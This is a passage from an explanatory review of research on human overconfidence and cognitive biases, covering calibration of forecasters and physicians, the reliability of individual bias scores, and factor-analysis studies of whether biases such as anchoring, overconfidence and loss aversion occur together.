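After adjusting for changes in bin width, Knüppel and Pavlova still found that forecasters expressed too little uncertainty in any forecast made in or before the first quarter of the year in question. But the adjustment requires a standard width, and they chose one point. For the stated uncertainty to match the errors, the bins would have to be 2 to 2.5 points wide for the longest forecasts and 1 point wide for the shortest. So the level of overconfidence depends on the form, but it is much safer to say that forecasters don't widen their estimates enough as they look further ahead.

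Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) found that people were better calibrated when they gave probabilities for a full set of bins than when they named a single interval. Bins may make people consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored. The finance chiefs might therefore have looked less overconfident on the economists' form. Li (2024) reports that different measures of precision correlate less than they should if they all measured the same thing, so a person who seems overprecise on one test may not on another.

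### Doctors and weather forecasters

Doctors' confidence is hard to score because the correct diagnosis may emerge late or not at all. In 1981 Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead asked physicians, before they saw a chest X-ray, to estimate the probability that patients with a cough had pneumonia. When physicians put the probability at nearly 90%, fewer than one in five patients had it.

Overconfidence may not explain all of this huge gap. Pneumonia was rare among these patients, and the physicians may have neglected its rarity, as most people neglect the rarity of Blue cabs in the taxi problem. Physicians who fear missing a dangerous illness also have a reason to give a high estimate.

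In 2013, Meyer and colleagues asked 118 physicians to diagnose four written cases and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The physicians were right 55% of the time on the two easier cases and 6% of the time on the two harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. These ratings are not probabilities, so subtracting accuracy from them would not measure overconfidence, but the small drop in confidence is still worrying.

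Moore and Healy point out that asking people how sure they are of a single answer also mixes two kinds of overconfidence. A physician who is too sure of a diagnosis has both overestimated their own performance and been overprecise, and a confidence rating can't separate the two.

Weather forecasters are the standard example of a well-calibrated profession. American forecasters have published probabilities of rain since the 1960s. Murphy and Winkler reported in 1977 that when forecasters in Chicago put the chance of rain at 30%, it rained close to 30% of the time, and their other percentages were about as accurate. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, since a forecaster in a city where it rains on 30% of days could be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every day. The Chicago forecasts were more useful than that because they gave high probabilities on some days and low ones on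 others.

Weather forecasters' working conditions probably help them stay well calibrated. They answer the same question every day, soon learn whether they were right, and have long records of how often it rains. A physician may never hear what became of a patient, and a finance chief who predicts next year's stock market has to wait a year for a single result. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore and Swift, 2017) reports that volunteers in a forecasting tournament were fairly well calibrated too, which suggests that good calibration is not limited to weather forecasting.

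### Could overprecision be an artefact?

Some critics attribute measured overconfidence to the way researchers choose questions. Researchers who want a challenging quiz tend to choose facts that mislead people, which makes someone who usually judges well look overconfident. In 1991 Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued that questions should be a random sample from a subject people know, and overconfidence shrinks when researchers choose them this way.

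This is a good objection to trivia quizzes and to Meyer and colleagues' harder cases. It is weaker against the economic forecasts, because nobody picks next year's growth rate to trick economists. It also doesn't explain why participants in Moore and Healy's experiment were overprecise on easy quizzes as well as hard ones.

Random error can make forecasters look overconfident when they aren't, a problem similar to the one Gigerenzer found in people's estimates of causes of death. Suppose forecasters have a good sense of how sure they should be, but sometimes write down a figure that is a little too high or too low. Some of the forecasts marked 100% should have been 90%, but none should have been 110%, so fewer than 100% of them will be correct. This may explain part of the shortfall among the most confident economists.

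Random error is much harder to accept as an explanation for the overall averages, because figures that are too high and too low largely cancel out. They may not cancel completely, since the bin a forecaster rates most likely will occasionally rank first only by accident, but the gap between 53% and 23% is too large for small errors to explain. Random variation in the width of intervals can also lower a hit rate, because making a range too narrow loses more hits than making it too wide by the same amount gains. But the finance chiefs' intervals were on average only a third as wide as the historical range, so random variation was not the only problem.

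A third possibility is that professionals know how uncertain they are but have reasons to hide it. A finance chief who told the board that shares would return between −13% and 29% would be giving a sound 80% interval, but one too wide to help the board much. Clients may also prefer an adviser who sounds sure. Yet the executives' survey did not require names, and about half of them gave none, so they had little to gain by appearing certain. They may still have understated their uncertainty out of habit.

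Moore and Healy ran a cleaner test by paying people according to a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Someone who gives 100% to one score earns $2 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. A person who is 60% sure of one score and 40% sure of another earns $1.52 on average by reporting those figures, but only $1.20 by claiming certainty. Participants were overprecise even though it cost them money.

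Mannes and Moore inferred people's confidence from how far they shifted their estimates when an error in one direction would be worse than an error in the other. Someone who knows their estimate could be far off should leave a large margin on the safe side, but people left too small a margin. Because the method doesn't ask people to state their confidence, clumsiness with percentages can't explain this result. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* reports the conclusion that excessive certainty explains at least part of overprecision.

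### Why people are too sure

*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) separates two sources of uncertainty. The commute time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia is uncertain because commutes vary. A person guessing it is also unsure how long commutes there usually are. A good estimate has to allow for both.

Suppose commutes have a variance of 100, and the error in a person's guess about the average commute has a variance of 50. The person's estimate of a single commute should have a variance of 150, the sum of the two. Someone who gives it a variance of 100 is right about the spread of commutes but still overprecise, because they have ignored their uncertainty about the average. If the distributions are bell-shaped, this person's 80% intervals will contain the true value only about 70% of the time.

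Overprecision could arise because people think the world varies less than it does, because they think they know more than they do, or because they recognise their ignorance but fail to widen their estimates to reflect it. In three experiments on everyday quantities such as commuting times, house values and temperatures, Soll and colleagues found most support for the third explanation. People's estimates were about as spread out as the real quantities. They were aware that they didn't know the distribution well, but did not know how to widen their estimates to account for this.

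This account fits the economists' long-range forecasts quite well. A forecast for the current quarter depends largely on data that have already begun to arrive, while one for the end of next year depends much more on the forecaster's model of the economy, which may be wrong. A forecaster who allows for the usual ups and downs but not for a faulty model will become more overconfident as the horizon lengthens, which is the pattern reported in Liberty Street Economics.

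The mistake that Soll and colleagues describe can't fully explain the finance chiefs' overconfidence, because their one-year intervals would have been far too narrow even for someone who knew the history of stock returns perfectly. The finance chiefs also seem to have either underestimated how much the market varies or believed they could predict it. Ben-David and colleagues found no relation between their forecasts and the returns that followed.

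Boutros and colleagues tracked executives who answered repeatedly and found that after a miss, they widened their next interval by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 12.3. At that rate an executive would need about 14 misses to reach the historical width of roughly 41 points, but the adjustments shrank from 3 points after a first miss to nothing by the ninth. The executives who started with the narrowest intervals also adjusted least, as one would expect if they held their views firmly enough to treat a single bad year as an exception.

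## How reliably can one person's biases be measured?

Most experiments on bias measure the average bias of a group. But an employer who wants to hire the least overconfident analyst, or a researcher who wants to know whether the same people are prone to both anchoring and herding, needs a score for each person. Such a score is useful only if it reflects lasting differences between people, and even a bias that is large in almost every group may not produce a useful score.

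### Why a strong effect can make a poor test

Suppose a high anchor adds 8 months to judges' sentences on average, and this effect varies little between judges, with a standard deviation of 1 month. A researcher who tests each judge will also pick up error, because the answer to any one case depends partly on the judge's mood and on how carefully the judge read the file. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 months, then

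reliability = variance of true differences / (variance of true differences + variance of error) = 1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1.

Only a tenth of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between the judges. The anchor affects almost all the judges, but a ranking from most to least susceptible would be mostly luck. If the anchor's true effect varied between judges with a standard deviation of 3 months, the reliability would rise to 0.5, although the average effect would still be 8 months.

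Experimenters favour tasks that affect everyone in much the same way, because these give clear results, but such tasks are bad at telling people apart. Hedge, Powell and Sumner named this the reliability paradox in 2018. The problem may be worse among professionals. If selection and training make judges more alike than the general public, a test that is reasonably reliable for the public will be less reliable for judges.

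Researchers can't observe the true differences between people, so they estimate reliability by measuring each person more than once. Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to different questions in the same test agree. It is usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. Alpha rises with both the number of questions and the correlation between them, and researchers usually want it to be at least 0.7. Retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions.

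Unreliable scores also hide relationships between biases, by an amount that the attenuation formula gives:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score).

Suppose susceptibility to anchoring has a true correlation of 0.5 with overconfidence, and the tests for them have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. Researchers can then expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.4), or about 0.17. Even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.35. A study needs about 30 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 260 to detect one of 0.17.

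Low reliability matters just as much when interpreting one person's result. If an analyst scores 20 points above average on a test with a reliability of 0.3, the best estimate of the analyst's true score is 6 points above average.

### Are some people easier to anchor?

Röseler and colleagues looked for lasting differences in how easily people are anchored, using a collection of more than 50,000 anchored estimates. Their reliability analysis covered 41 studies with 9,825 participants, each of whom had answered at least two anchoring questions. One of their scoring methods puts each estimate on a scale where the anchor is 0 and the true value is 1. If the anchor is 6 and the true value is 5, an estimate of 5.1 scores 0.9. If some people are generally easier to anchor, those who stay close to the anchor when estimating the length of the Rio Grande should also do so when estimating daily births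 in the United States.

The studies showed little sign that people who were more anchored on one question were also more anchored on others. Across four scoring methods, the average correlation between questions was 0.126. A typical study asked six questions, which at that correlation gives a reliability (alpha) of about 0.46. A test would need about 17 questions to reach 0.7. Anchoring was not weak in these studies, with an average *g* of 0.7, and studies with larger effects did not have more reliable scores.

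The few reliable scores generally seemed to measure something other than how easily a person is anchored. If all the anchors in a test are too high, a person who tends to give high numbers will stay close to them and look easy to anchor. Röseler and colleagues found that people's scores in these studies were closely related to the size of their estimates. The highest correlation between questions, 0.93, came from an experiment in which people saw a single anchor and then said what they would pay for three hotels at once. Consistent answers are to be expected under those conditions.

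Anchoring may affect everyone about equally, or a person's susceptibility may change from one moment to the next. People may also differ in ways that are hard to detect because they know more about some questions than others. None of the data came from experts, and an estate agent who values houses every day might be more consistent than a student who answers one question about a river and another about births.

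Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, is more hopeful about anchoring, largely because of a different design by Teovanović and colleagues. People first estimate a quantity without an anchor, then later see an anchor calculated from their own answer and estimate again. Someone who first guesses 1,000, sees an anchor of 1,800 and changes the guess to 1,200 has moved a quarter of the way to the anchor. Teovanović and colleagues reported a reliability of 0.77 with 24 questions, and Berthet got 0.68 with 12.

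Röseler and colleagues left out studies in which people give their own estimate before receiving advice because, they argue, the first estimate acts as a second anchor. A low score in such a study might mean that a person resists anchors, or only that they are attached to their first answer. The two sets of results also conflict less than they appear to. An alpha of 0.77 from 24 questions implies an average correlation between questions of only about 0.12, almost exactly what Röseler and colleagues found. Teovanović and colleagues got a more reliable total score mainly by asking more questions.

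### Tests that cover many biases

Researchers studying several biases at once often ask one question about each and count the correct answers. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, tested whether the choice of question matters. They wrote two versions of a survey on 13 biases and gave one version to each of 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian university students. Every question had four possible answers, one of them correct.

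The total scores had alphas of only 0.37 and 0.23. Alphas this low could mean that the individual questions were unreliable, or that the 13 biases had little to do with one another. But the wording of the questions clearly mattered. In one version, 32% of people avoided the conjunction fallacy (judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone), compared with only 8% in the other. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 24 people in 100 would pass one version and fail the other.

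Aczel and colleagues wondered whether rewriting the questions had spoiled them, so they ran a second study with 527 people and three sets of questions from earlier research. The share of people who noticed that small samples are less trustworthy ranged from 17% to 82%, depending on the question.

Some of the questions also have debatable answers. In one from the first study, a broker usually makes profitable deals in 60% of cases but has just failed nine times in a row. People had to choose 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% as the chance of success next time. The correct answer was 60%, and anything higher counted as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. But the chance of a broker with a 60% success rate failing nine times in a row is only about 1 in 3,800. A sensible person might suspect that the broker had got worse, but no answer below 60% was available.

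A more careful approach is to ask several questions about each bias. The best-known test of this kind is the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, which Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published in 2007. It includes tasks on three biases, as well as skills such as applying decision rules and recognising social norms:

- To measure framing, it presents the same problems once as gains and once as losses, at different points in the test. People rate how strongly they prefer one option on a six-point scale, and their score is the average difference between the two ratings.
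- To measure overconfidence, it asks general knowledge questions with two possible answers. People say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% to 100%, and their score is their average confidence minus the percentage they got right.
- To measure the sunk cost fallacy, it asks whether people would continue with something unrewarding because they have already spent money, time or effort on it.

According to Berthet, the alphas for the battery's tasks range from 0.54 to 0.77 and retest reliability is about 0.5. So someone who scores 20 points above average the first time can be expected to score only about 10 points above average the next time.

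Berthet tried to repeat and improve these measures. In the first study, of 157 French students, the framing measure had an alpha of only 0.15, possibly because the students noticed that they were answering the same problem twice. In the next study, Berthet doubled the number of problems and gave the two versions different stories, such as a runaway driverless car in one and a runaway train in the other, each threatening 120 lives. The alpha rose to 0.74, but the second group was also older and better educated, so the new stories may not fully explain the rise.

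The reliability of overconfidence scores rose from 0.36 to 0.81 when Berthet replaced general knowledge questions with reasoning problems. People's confidence had been fairly consistent, but the number of general knowledge questions they got right had depended heavily on which facts came up. However, accuracy is half of the calculation, so the new score may be reliable partly because it measures how good people are at reasoning.

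The sunk cost questions never became reliable. One asked people who were already full whether they would finish a dessert they had ordered. In the last study, the alpha was 0.08. The average answer was 3.61 on a scale from 1 (the best choice) to 6 (the worst), which gives a *d* of 2.99. This is very large, but it means less than it appears to because it compares the average with the lowest possible answer. People who answered by rolling a die would average 3.5 and produce a *d* of about 3.3, with an alpha of around zero.

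*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) later collected tests that give each person a score, and made the questions available online. In one test, people read about Dominique, who studies engineering, likes beer and loud music, and took part in a study of 996 women and 4 men. They then estimate the probability that Dominique is a man. Another test asks people to choose eight questions from a list of 20 to find out whether a job candidate is extroverted. They show confirmation bias if they favour questions that assume the candidate is extroverted, such as "what events make you feel popular with people?"

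The inventory covers 41 biases and 108 studies. The reliabilities vary widely, even for the same bias:

| Bias | Internal consistency | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Overconfidence | 0.55 to 0.94 | 0.47 and 0.54 |
| Framing effect | 0.17 to 0.85 | 0.45 and 0.58 |
| Sunk cost fallacy | 0.03 to 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Judging decisions by their outcome | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.78 |

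Berthet and de Gardelle conclude that most published values of internal consistency are above 0.7. However, only 14 of the 78 studies that asked several questions about a bias reported how reliable the scores were, and researchers who get a low figure have little reason to publish it. Only two studies reported retest reliability, which matters more to an employer who wants to know how someone will behave next year.

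Herding and loss aversion are missing from the table. The inventory doesn't list herding, and the studies it covers measured loss aversion only with single questions, which can't be used to calculate internal consistency. The search would have missed some research because it required phrases such as "individual differences" and "cognitive bias" in the title or summary.

Even a reliable score may be only weakly related to decisions outside the test. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that people who scored better on their test battery reported fewer bad outcomes in life, including small ones such as renting a film and returning it unwatched. Erceg and colleagues gave people a set of bias tasks in 2022 and found that the results did not predict such outcomes or satisfaction with work, and that personality was a better predictor.

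### Asking professionals about their own biases

Long tests are hard to give to busy professionals, so some researchers ask them to describe their own behaviour instead. In *Biases at the Bank*, Cilia and Meier (2026) surveyed 72 people who worked in British investment banking, 40 women and 32 men. They recruited personal contacts, partly through LinkedIn, and asked them to pass the survey on. Half the participants had no qualification beyond school or college, and the survey did not record their jobs.

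The survey had five questions each on overconfidence, herding, loss aversion and overreaction. Participants answered on five-point scales, such as "always" to "never" or "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One statement about herding was "I feel more confident with my decisions, when they are aligned with others." One about loss aversion was "The fear of losing money has an impact on my decision-making."

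Scores for each bias could run from 5 to 25. The averages were 18.3 for loss aversion, 16.1 for overreaction, 15.7 for overconfidence and 14.5 for herding. Men rated themselves 1.9 points more overconfident than women did (*d* = 0.57), though with so few people the true difference could be from about 0.3 to 3.5 points. Older women reported less herding than younger women. The alphas ranged from 0.68 to 0.81, higher than those of many tasks in the inventory.

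Cilia and Meier take these scores as evidence that biases persist among professionals, but the scores have no benchmark for unbiased judgement. Someone who often believes their judgement is better than average may be right, and a banker who relies on colleagues' advice when uncertain may be using good information. The average loss aversion score is above the midpoint of the scale, but the midpoint is not the score of an unbiased person.

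One question offered a choice between a certain £100 and a gamble with equal chances of winning £200 or losing £50. Choosing the £100 counted towards loss aversion. But the gamble is worth only £75 on average (½ × 200 − ½ × 50), so even someone with no loss aversion (a lambda of 1) should take the £100.

A high alpha doesn't solve this problem. It means that people answered similar questions in similar ways, which they would also do if all the questions measured their self-image.

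People may also be unable to report a bias they haven't noticed. Most of the lawyers who threw loaded dice called the number irrelevant to their sentences, and few of the estate agents in Tucson listed the asking price among their main considerations. Both groups would probably have scored low on a questionnaire about anchoring. Overconfidence is especially hard to measure by self-report, because a person who overrates their own judgement may also think they are good at recognising its limits.

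### Do self-ratings match behaviour?

The largest comparison of self-ratings and behaviour concerns economic preferences such as willingness to take risks. *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025) used data from about 13,000 people, including representative samples of Americans. Participants rated themselves from 0 to 10 on questions such as how willing they generally were to take risks. They also made choices with real money, such as naming the certain sum they would accept instead of a lottery ticket.

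In one sample of 1,950 Americans, self-rated and actual risk-taking correlated at 0.13, even after Chapman and colleagues corrected for unreliability. The correlation was about zero for impatience and highest for altruism, at 0.32. Self-rated risk-taking was more closely related to how much money people gave away (0.19) than to the risks they took.

Both measures of risk, the self-rating and the lottery task, were fairly reliable. When people answered the same self-rating question twice in one survey, their answers correlated at 0.82, and two versions of the lottery task correlated at 0.75. But people's self-ratings were only weakly related to their choices in the lottery task.

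Chapman and colleagues treat the choices with money as the standard, as is usual in economics. A self-rating might instead reflect something that lottery choices don't capture, such as how a person drives or whether they would change careers. Most participants were also members of the public or students, and bankers may know their own attitudes to financial risk better. But a questionnaire on loss aversion is meant to measure how people weigh gains and losses of money, and these results are a good reason to check it against actual choices.

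### Errors that questionnaires share

Random error weakens correlations, but shared-method error, which affects two measures in the same way, can create them. Suppose herding and overreaction are unrelated, but a fifth of the variation in each questionnaire score comes from how readily people agree with statements. The two scores will then have a correlation of 0.2. In the bankers' survey, agreeing with a statement always raised the bias score, so readiness to agree could have contributed to the correlation of 0.32 between herding and overreaction among women.

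Readiness to agree can't explain why overconfidence and loss aversion had a correlation of −0.48 in the whole sample, since it would push both scores up. A wish to appear bold could explain it, because someone who sees themselves as a fearless banker will agree that they are more confident than others and deny that they fear losing money, however they actually trade. The attenuation formula would change the correlation to −0.61, but this correction is valid only if all the error is random. If the two scores share an error, the correction exaggerates its effect on the correlation.

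Researchers can avoid much of this problem by measuring the two things in different ways, as de Klerk, Enslin and Hall largely did in *Professional skepticism and behavioral bias in financial professionals*. Their 298 participants were mostly South African chartered accountants and trainees. The accountants rated statements about their own professional scepticism, including how questioning they were and how much they liked to search for knowledge. For most of the biases, they instead had to solve a problem. To test for confirmation bias, for example, the researchers asked which pieces of information participants would need to accept or reject a claim, and 79% chose wrongly. Only overconfidence was tested with more than one question. The test involved a general self-comparison and two quizzes, and 48% of the accountants ranked themselves too high while 24% ranked themselves too low.

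Overall scepticism was not significantly related to any of the five biases. Accountants who describe themselves as sceptical may be no better at avoiding bias, but one would also expect this result from a noisy test. If the scepticism scale had a reliability of 0.8 and a single bias question 0.3, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15.

The researchers also divided scepticism into six parts and reported five links with particular biases. Two of these links were the opposite of what was expected. For example, accountants who liked searching for knowledge were more likely to expect an investment's past performance to continue. These links are weak evidence. The study tested 35 hypotheses and accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance, so three or four links would be expected even if scepticism had no effect. When de Klerk and colleagues reran part of the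 analysis with a simpler statistical model, only one of three links remained.

### What a questionnaire can measure well

Questionnaires work much better when the answers can be right or wrong, like the finance chiefs' ranges for the stock market. Those ranges were also linked to the ones they gave for their own companies' projects, which suggests a lasting difference between executives and not just careless answers.

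A single question can also be good enough to describe a group. Individual errors largely cancel out in an average, so if 79% of accountants fail a fair question about confirmation bias, that is useful to know even though the question can't identify which accountants most need training. But the question has to be fair. In the accountants' problem about past performance, one investment had done well and cost more, while the other had done badly and cost less. If both prices were correct, as the researchers say, it is hard to see why choosing either investment would be a mistake.

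Self-ratings remain the natural way to find out what people think of themselves. A bank might want to know that its staff feel stressed about possible losses, or that its younger employees are more comfortable agreeing with the majority. Those feelings could affect who speaks up in a meeting or asks for help, but the bank would have to examine the trades themselves to find out whether they are affected too.

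## Do the biases occur together in the same people?

At one extreme, people might differ in a general tendency to err, so that an analyst who is easily anchored is also prone to overconfidence and the other biases. Mental ability works roughly like this, since people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. At the other extreme, each bias might have its own causes, and a person's score on one would not help predict their scores on the others.

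If people had a general tendency toward bias, all the biases would correlate positively with one another. If the biases were unrelated, the correlations would scatter around zero. The biases could also form clusters, with high correlations inside each cluster and low ones between clusters. Unreliable tests make real relationships look weaker, so the most useful studies either measured each bias reliably or corrected for measurement error.

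### How factor analysis works

Seventeen biases form 136 pairs, too many correlations to interpret one by one. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could account for them. A loading is the strength of the link between a bias and a factor. If two biases have only one factor in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 give a correlation of 0.4. A computer finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the correlations at once. Several of the studies below used principal component analysis, a closely related method.

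Researchers still have to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. The number of tasks also limits how many factors they can find. Ceschi, Costantini and colleagues, in *Dimensions of decision-making*, point out that a factor needs at least three tasks to be interpretable, so a study with seven tasks can't identify more than two. Most earlier studies used seven to ten tasks, and several of them reported two factors.

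### Seventeen biases in 845 Americans

Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We Are All Behavioral, More or Less*, tested 845 adults for 17 biases, including loss aversion, three kinds of overconfidence, mistakes about probability and compound interest, and inconsistent choices. The participants came from an online panel designed to represent the American population. They answered about an hour of questions in 2014 or 2015, and the same questions again about three years later. They received a flat fee, and nearly all the choices were hypothetical.

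The median person showed 10 of the 17 biases. Nobody showed all 17, but about 95% of people showed at least six. However, the threshold for counting someone as biased was low. For example, the 63% of people who turned down at least one of two favourable gambles with a small possible loss counted as loss averse. Where people could err in either direction, Stango and Zinman generally counted only the more common direction as a bias. Someone who made only random errors on such a task would therefore count as biased about half the time.

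The number of biases per person had a standard deviation of 2.0 to 2.2. If the 17 biases were independent and each had a 60% chance of appearing, the standard deviation would be √(17 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 2.0. The raw counts are therefore little evidence that some people are generally much more biased than others. Error in the individual tests could be masking such a difference, which is why the second round of testing matters.

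### Using the second round to correct for error

The second round shows how reliable each test is, so researchers can use the attenuation formula to estimate the true correlations. If two biases have an observed correlation of 0.10 and each test has a retest reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.20. Stango and Zinman used a more elaborate method based on the same logic.

The correction works if the errors in the two rounds are unrelated. If a person misreads a question in the same way both times, the method counts the mistake as a real bias. If people's biases change over the three years, the method may count the change as error and correct too much. *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable* (2020), a companion paper on 25 biases, reports that people's biases were largely stable over this period. The correction also makes estimates less precise. One corrected correlation was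 1.06, although a true correlation can't exceed 1.

After correction, the average correlation between biases was 0.13. If a single factor loaded equally on every bias, it would account for 13% of the variation in each. The four tests of cognitive skill in the same survey had an average correlation of 0.58, so the biases have much less in common than cognitive skills do.

Stango and Zinman also sorted the biases into six groups of related ones, such as the three kinds of overconfidence. The average correlation was 0.25 within groups and 0.11 between them. But two of the measures of inconsistent choice used the same 11 decisions, and their correlation was 1.00. Without that pair, the average within groups is about 0.19, which is not much higher than the average between groups.

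### One factor or several?

Stango and Zinman then analysed the 17 biases together with 12 other measures, covering cognitive skills, personality, patience and attitudes to risk. Eight factors accounted for 64% of the variation in the 29 measures. The largest accounted for 23% and combined low cognitive skills with two kinds of overconfidence and several mistakes about probability and compound interest. Another combined inconsistent choices with forgetfulness, and a third was mainly about impatience.

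In the published version, *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less*, Stango and Zinman (2023) analysed only the biases and the measures of patience and risk, 20 in all, and settled on four factors. These reflected beliefs, the quality of decisions, impatience, and attitudes to risk and uncertainty. The number of factors therefore depends partly on what goes into the analysis. People with more biased beliefs also tended to make poorer-quality decisions and to have lower cognitive skills. Stango and Zinman take this as support for theories in which basic limits on thinking or attention produce several biases at once. That would be a limited general tendency, since it leaves out many of the biases.

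A study with more reliable tests gives even less support to a general tendency towards bias. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, measured seven biases in 243 undergraduates, including anchoring and overconfidence. All the tests except the one for hindsight bias had a reliability above 0.7, yet the correlations between biases were below 0.20. With reliabilities of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a true one of about 0.29, so the biases are unlikely to be strongly related even after allowing for measurement error. Teovanović and colleagues found two factors but doubted that these were robust.

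The best evidence for a single factor comes from the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, found that one factor described the battery's six tasks reasonably well. When they added four more bias tasks, two factors fitted better. The battery may therefore measure a general decision-making skill that does not extend to biases it does not test.

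Ceschi and colleagues gave 17 bias tasks to 289 Italian students and found three dimensions that were not significantly related to one another. The first consisted of mistakes about probability and frequency, and the second of anchoring and similar effects. The third ranged from students who were optimistic and rated themselves safer than the average driver to students who overvalued what they owned or had already spent. The three dimensions accounted for only 32% of the variation, so most of the differences between students were specific to single tasks or were error. The researchers also confirmed their model on the same students they had used to find it, which is a weak test.

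### Which clusters recur?

Mistakes about probability and frequency form the most dependable cluster. They appear together in Ceschi and colleagues' first dimension and in Stango and Zinman's largest factor. One of Berthet and colleagues' two factors also reflects "mindware gaps", a term for missing knowledge of probability and logic. People who lack this knowledge will make mistakes on many problems, so these mistakes should tend to occur together.

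Overestimating one's own score and ranking oneself too high are also correlated (0.46 in Stango and Zinman's panel). In *Econographics*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested 1,000 American adults on 21 kinds of behaviour, mostly with real money, and found that these two fell into the same component.

Overprecision is less consistently related to the other two kinds of overconfidence. In *Econographics*, Chapman and colleagues found that it belonged to the same component as the other two, but in Stango and Zinman's panel its correlations with them were only 0.19 and 0.06. The two studies measured overprecision differently. Chapman and colleagues asked people to estimate facts, such as the year the telephone was invented, and to say how close they thought they were. Stango and Zinman recorded whether people claimed to be 100% certain about their quiz answers or their future income, which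 separates only the most extreme people from everyone else. Even in *Econographics*, the overconfidence component split in two when the researchers kept seven components instead of six.

The studies also conflict over whether loss aversion explains the endowment effect, which is the result of the mug experiment. *The empirical relationship between nonstandard economic behaviors* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2019) reports a strong correlation between the two among 190 people in a laboratory. In an earlier version of the paper, *Is it All Connected?*, loss aversion and the endowment effect formed a component of their own.

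Chapman and colleagues found no clear loss aversion component. In their survey, people who avoided gambles that mixed gains with losses tended to have a smaller endowment effect. The correlation was −0.53, but loss aversion should make it positive. This may be partly because the object on sale was a lottery ticket, and people who like gambling will accept mixed gambles and also demand more for a ticket. Even so, a high score on one supposed test of loss aversion doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

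It is also uncertain which group of biases the framing effect belongs to. Ceschi and colleagues expected it to group with the biases about losses, but it grouped with anchoring instead, and their model fitted better when they let it belong to both groups.

### Are cleverer people less biased?

In Stango and Zinman's panel, the average correlation between biases and cognitive skills was −0.25, so people with higher skills were somewhat less biased. The relationship was strongest for overestimation, overplacement, and mistakes about probability and investment growth, and close to zero for overprecision. Ceschi and colleagues cite research by Stanovich and West in which students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, were less likely to neglect base rates, the mistake in the taxi problem. They also cite evidence that anchoring is weaker in people with higher cognitive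 ability.

Teovanović and colleagues found weaker relationships. None of the seven biases they measured had a correlation as large as 0.25 with intelligence or with cognitive reflection, the ability to resist an intuitive but wrong answer. Their participants were all undergraduates, who probably vary less in ability than the general public, and this would reduce the correlations.

Part of the relationship between overconfidence and ability comes from the scoring, because overconfidence is calculated partly from a person's accuracy. If everyone expected a perfect score, the people who got the most questions wrong would be the most overconfident, and the correlation with ability would be −1. In the American panel, overestimation on a numeracy quiz had a correlation of −0.98 with numeracy. Stango and Zinman checked that overconfidence still belonged to the same factor when they left out the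 two ability tests on which it was based. This doesn't fully remove the problem, because the overconfidence scores still included the wrong answers.

Chapman and colleagues found that their overconfidence component correlated at −0.23 with IQ and −0.12 with cognitive reflection. They also used the IQ questions to score one of the three kinds of overconfidence, so −0.12 is probably the fairer estimate of the link between overconfidence and cognitive ability.

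Loss aversion, by contrast, was greater among people with higher cognitive skills in Stango and Zinman's panel, with an average correlation of 0.25. The correlation was similar for all four tests, which covered reasoning, numeracy, financial knowledge and concentration. Stango and Zinman cite another American study, by Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, that also found a positive relationship.

This fits better with the view that loss aversion is a preference than with the view that it is a failure of reasoning. It also suggests that intelligence doesn't explain why the private bankers and fund managers in earlier studies were less loss averse than most people.

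Cognitive skill is a poor predictor of how biased a particular person is. Stango and Zinman found that the number of biases varied more within the best-educated group than between the best and least educated groups. Income, personality, age and the other characteristics they recorded also explained little of the variation. Some of this variation came from error in the tests, which no characteristic could predict.

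### The four biases in pairs

Researchers have tested few of the possible pairs among anchoring, herding, loss aversion and overconfidence.

| Pair | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anchoring and overconfidence | Correlation below 0.20 (Teovanović and colleagues) |
| Anchoring and loss aversion | Indirect: anchoring and the endowment effect belonged to separate dimensions (Ceschi and colleagues) |
| Overconfidence and loss aversion | Correlations of −0.33 for overplacement, −0.18 for overestimation and 0.00 for overprecision (Stango and Zinman) |
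| Herding and any of the others | Not covered by these three studies |

Herding is probably missing because it is harder to test. A test of anchoring needs only a question and a number, but a good test of herding has to give people private information, show them what others chose, and repeat this often enough to see whom they follow. The survey of British bankers did cover herding, but it relied on their descriptions of themselves.

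More than one kind of test supports the negative relationship between overconfidence and loss aversion. The Italian students showed a similar pattern, with optimism at the opposite end of a dimension from the endowment effect, and the bankers' self-ratings of the two biases were also negatively correlated. People who expect to win may pay less attention to what they could lose. But cognitive skill could also produce the relationship, because people with higher skill tend to be less overconfident and more loss averse.

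A partial correlation estimates what would remain among people with the same level of skill:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²)).

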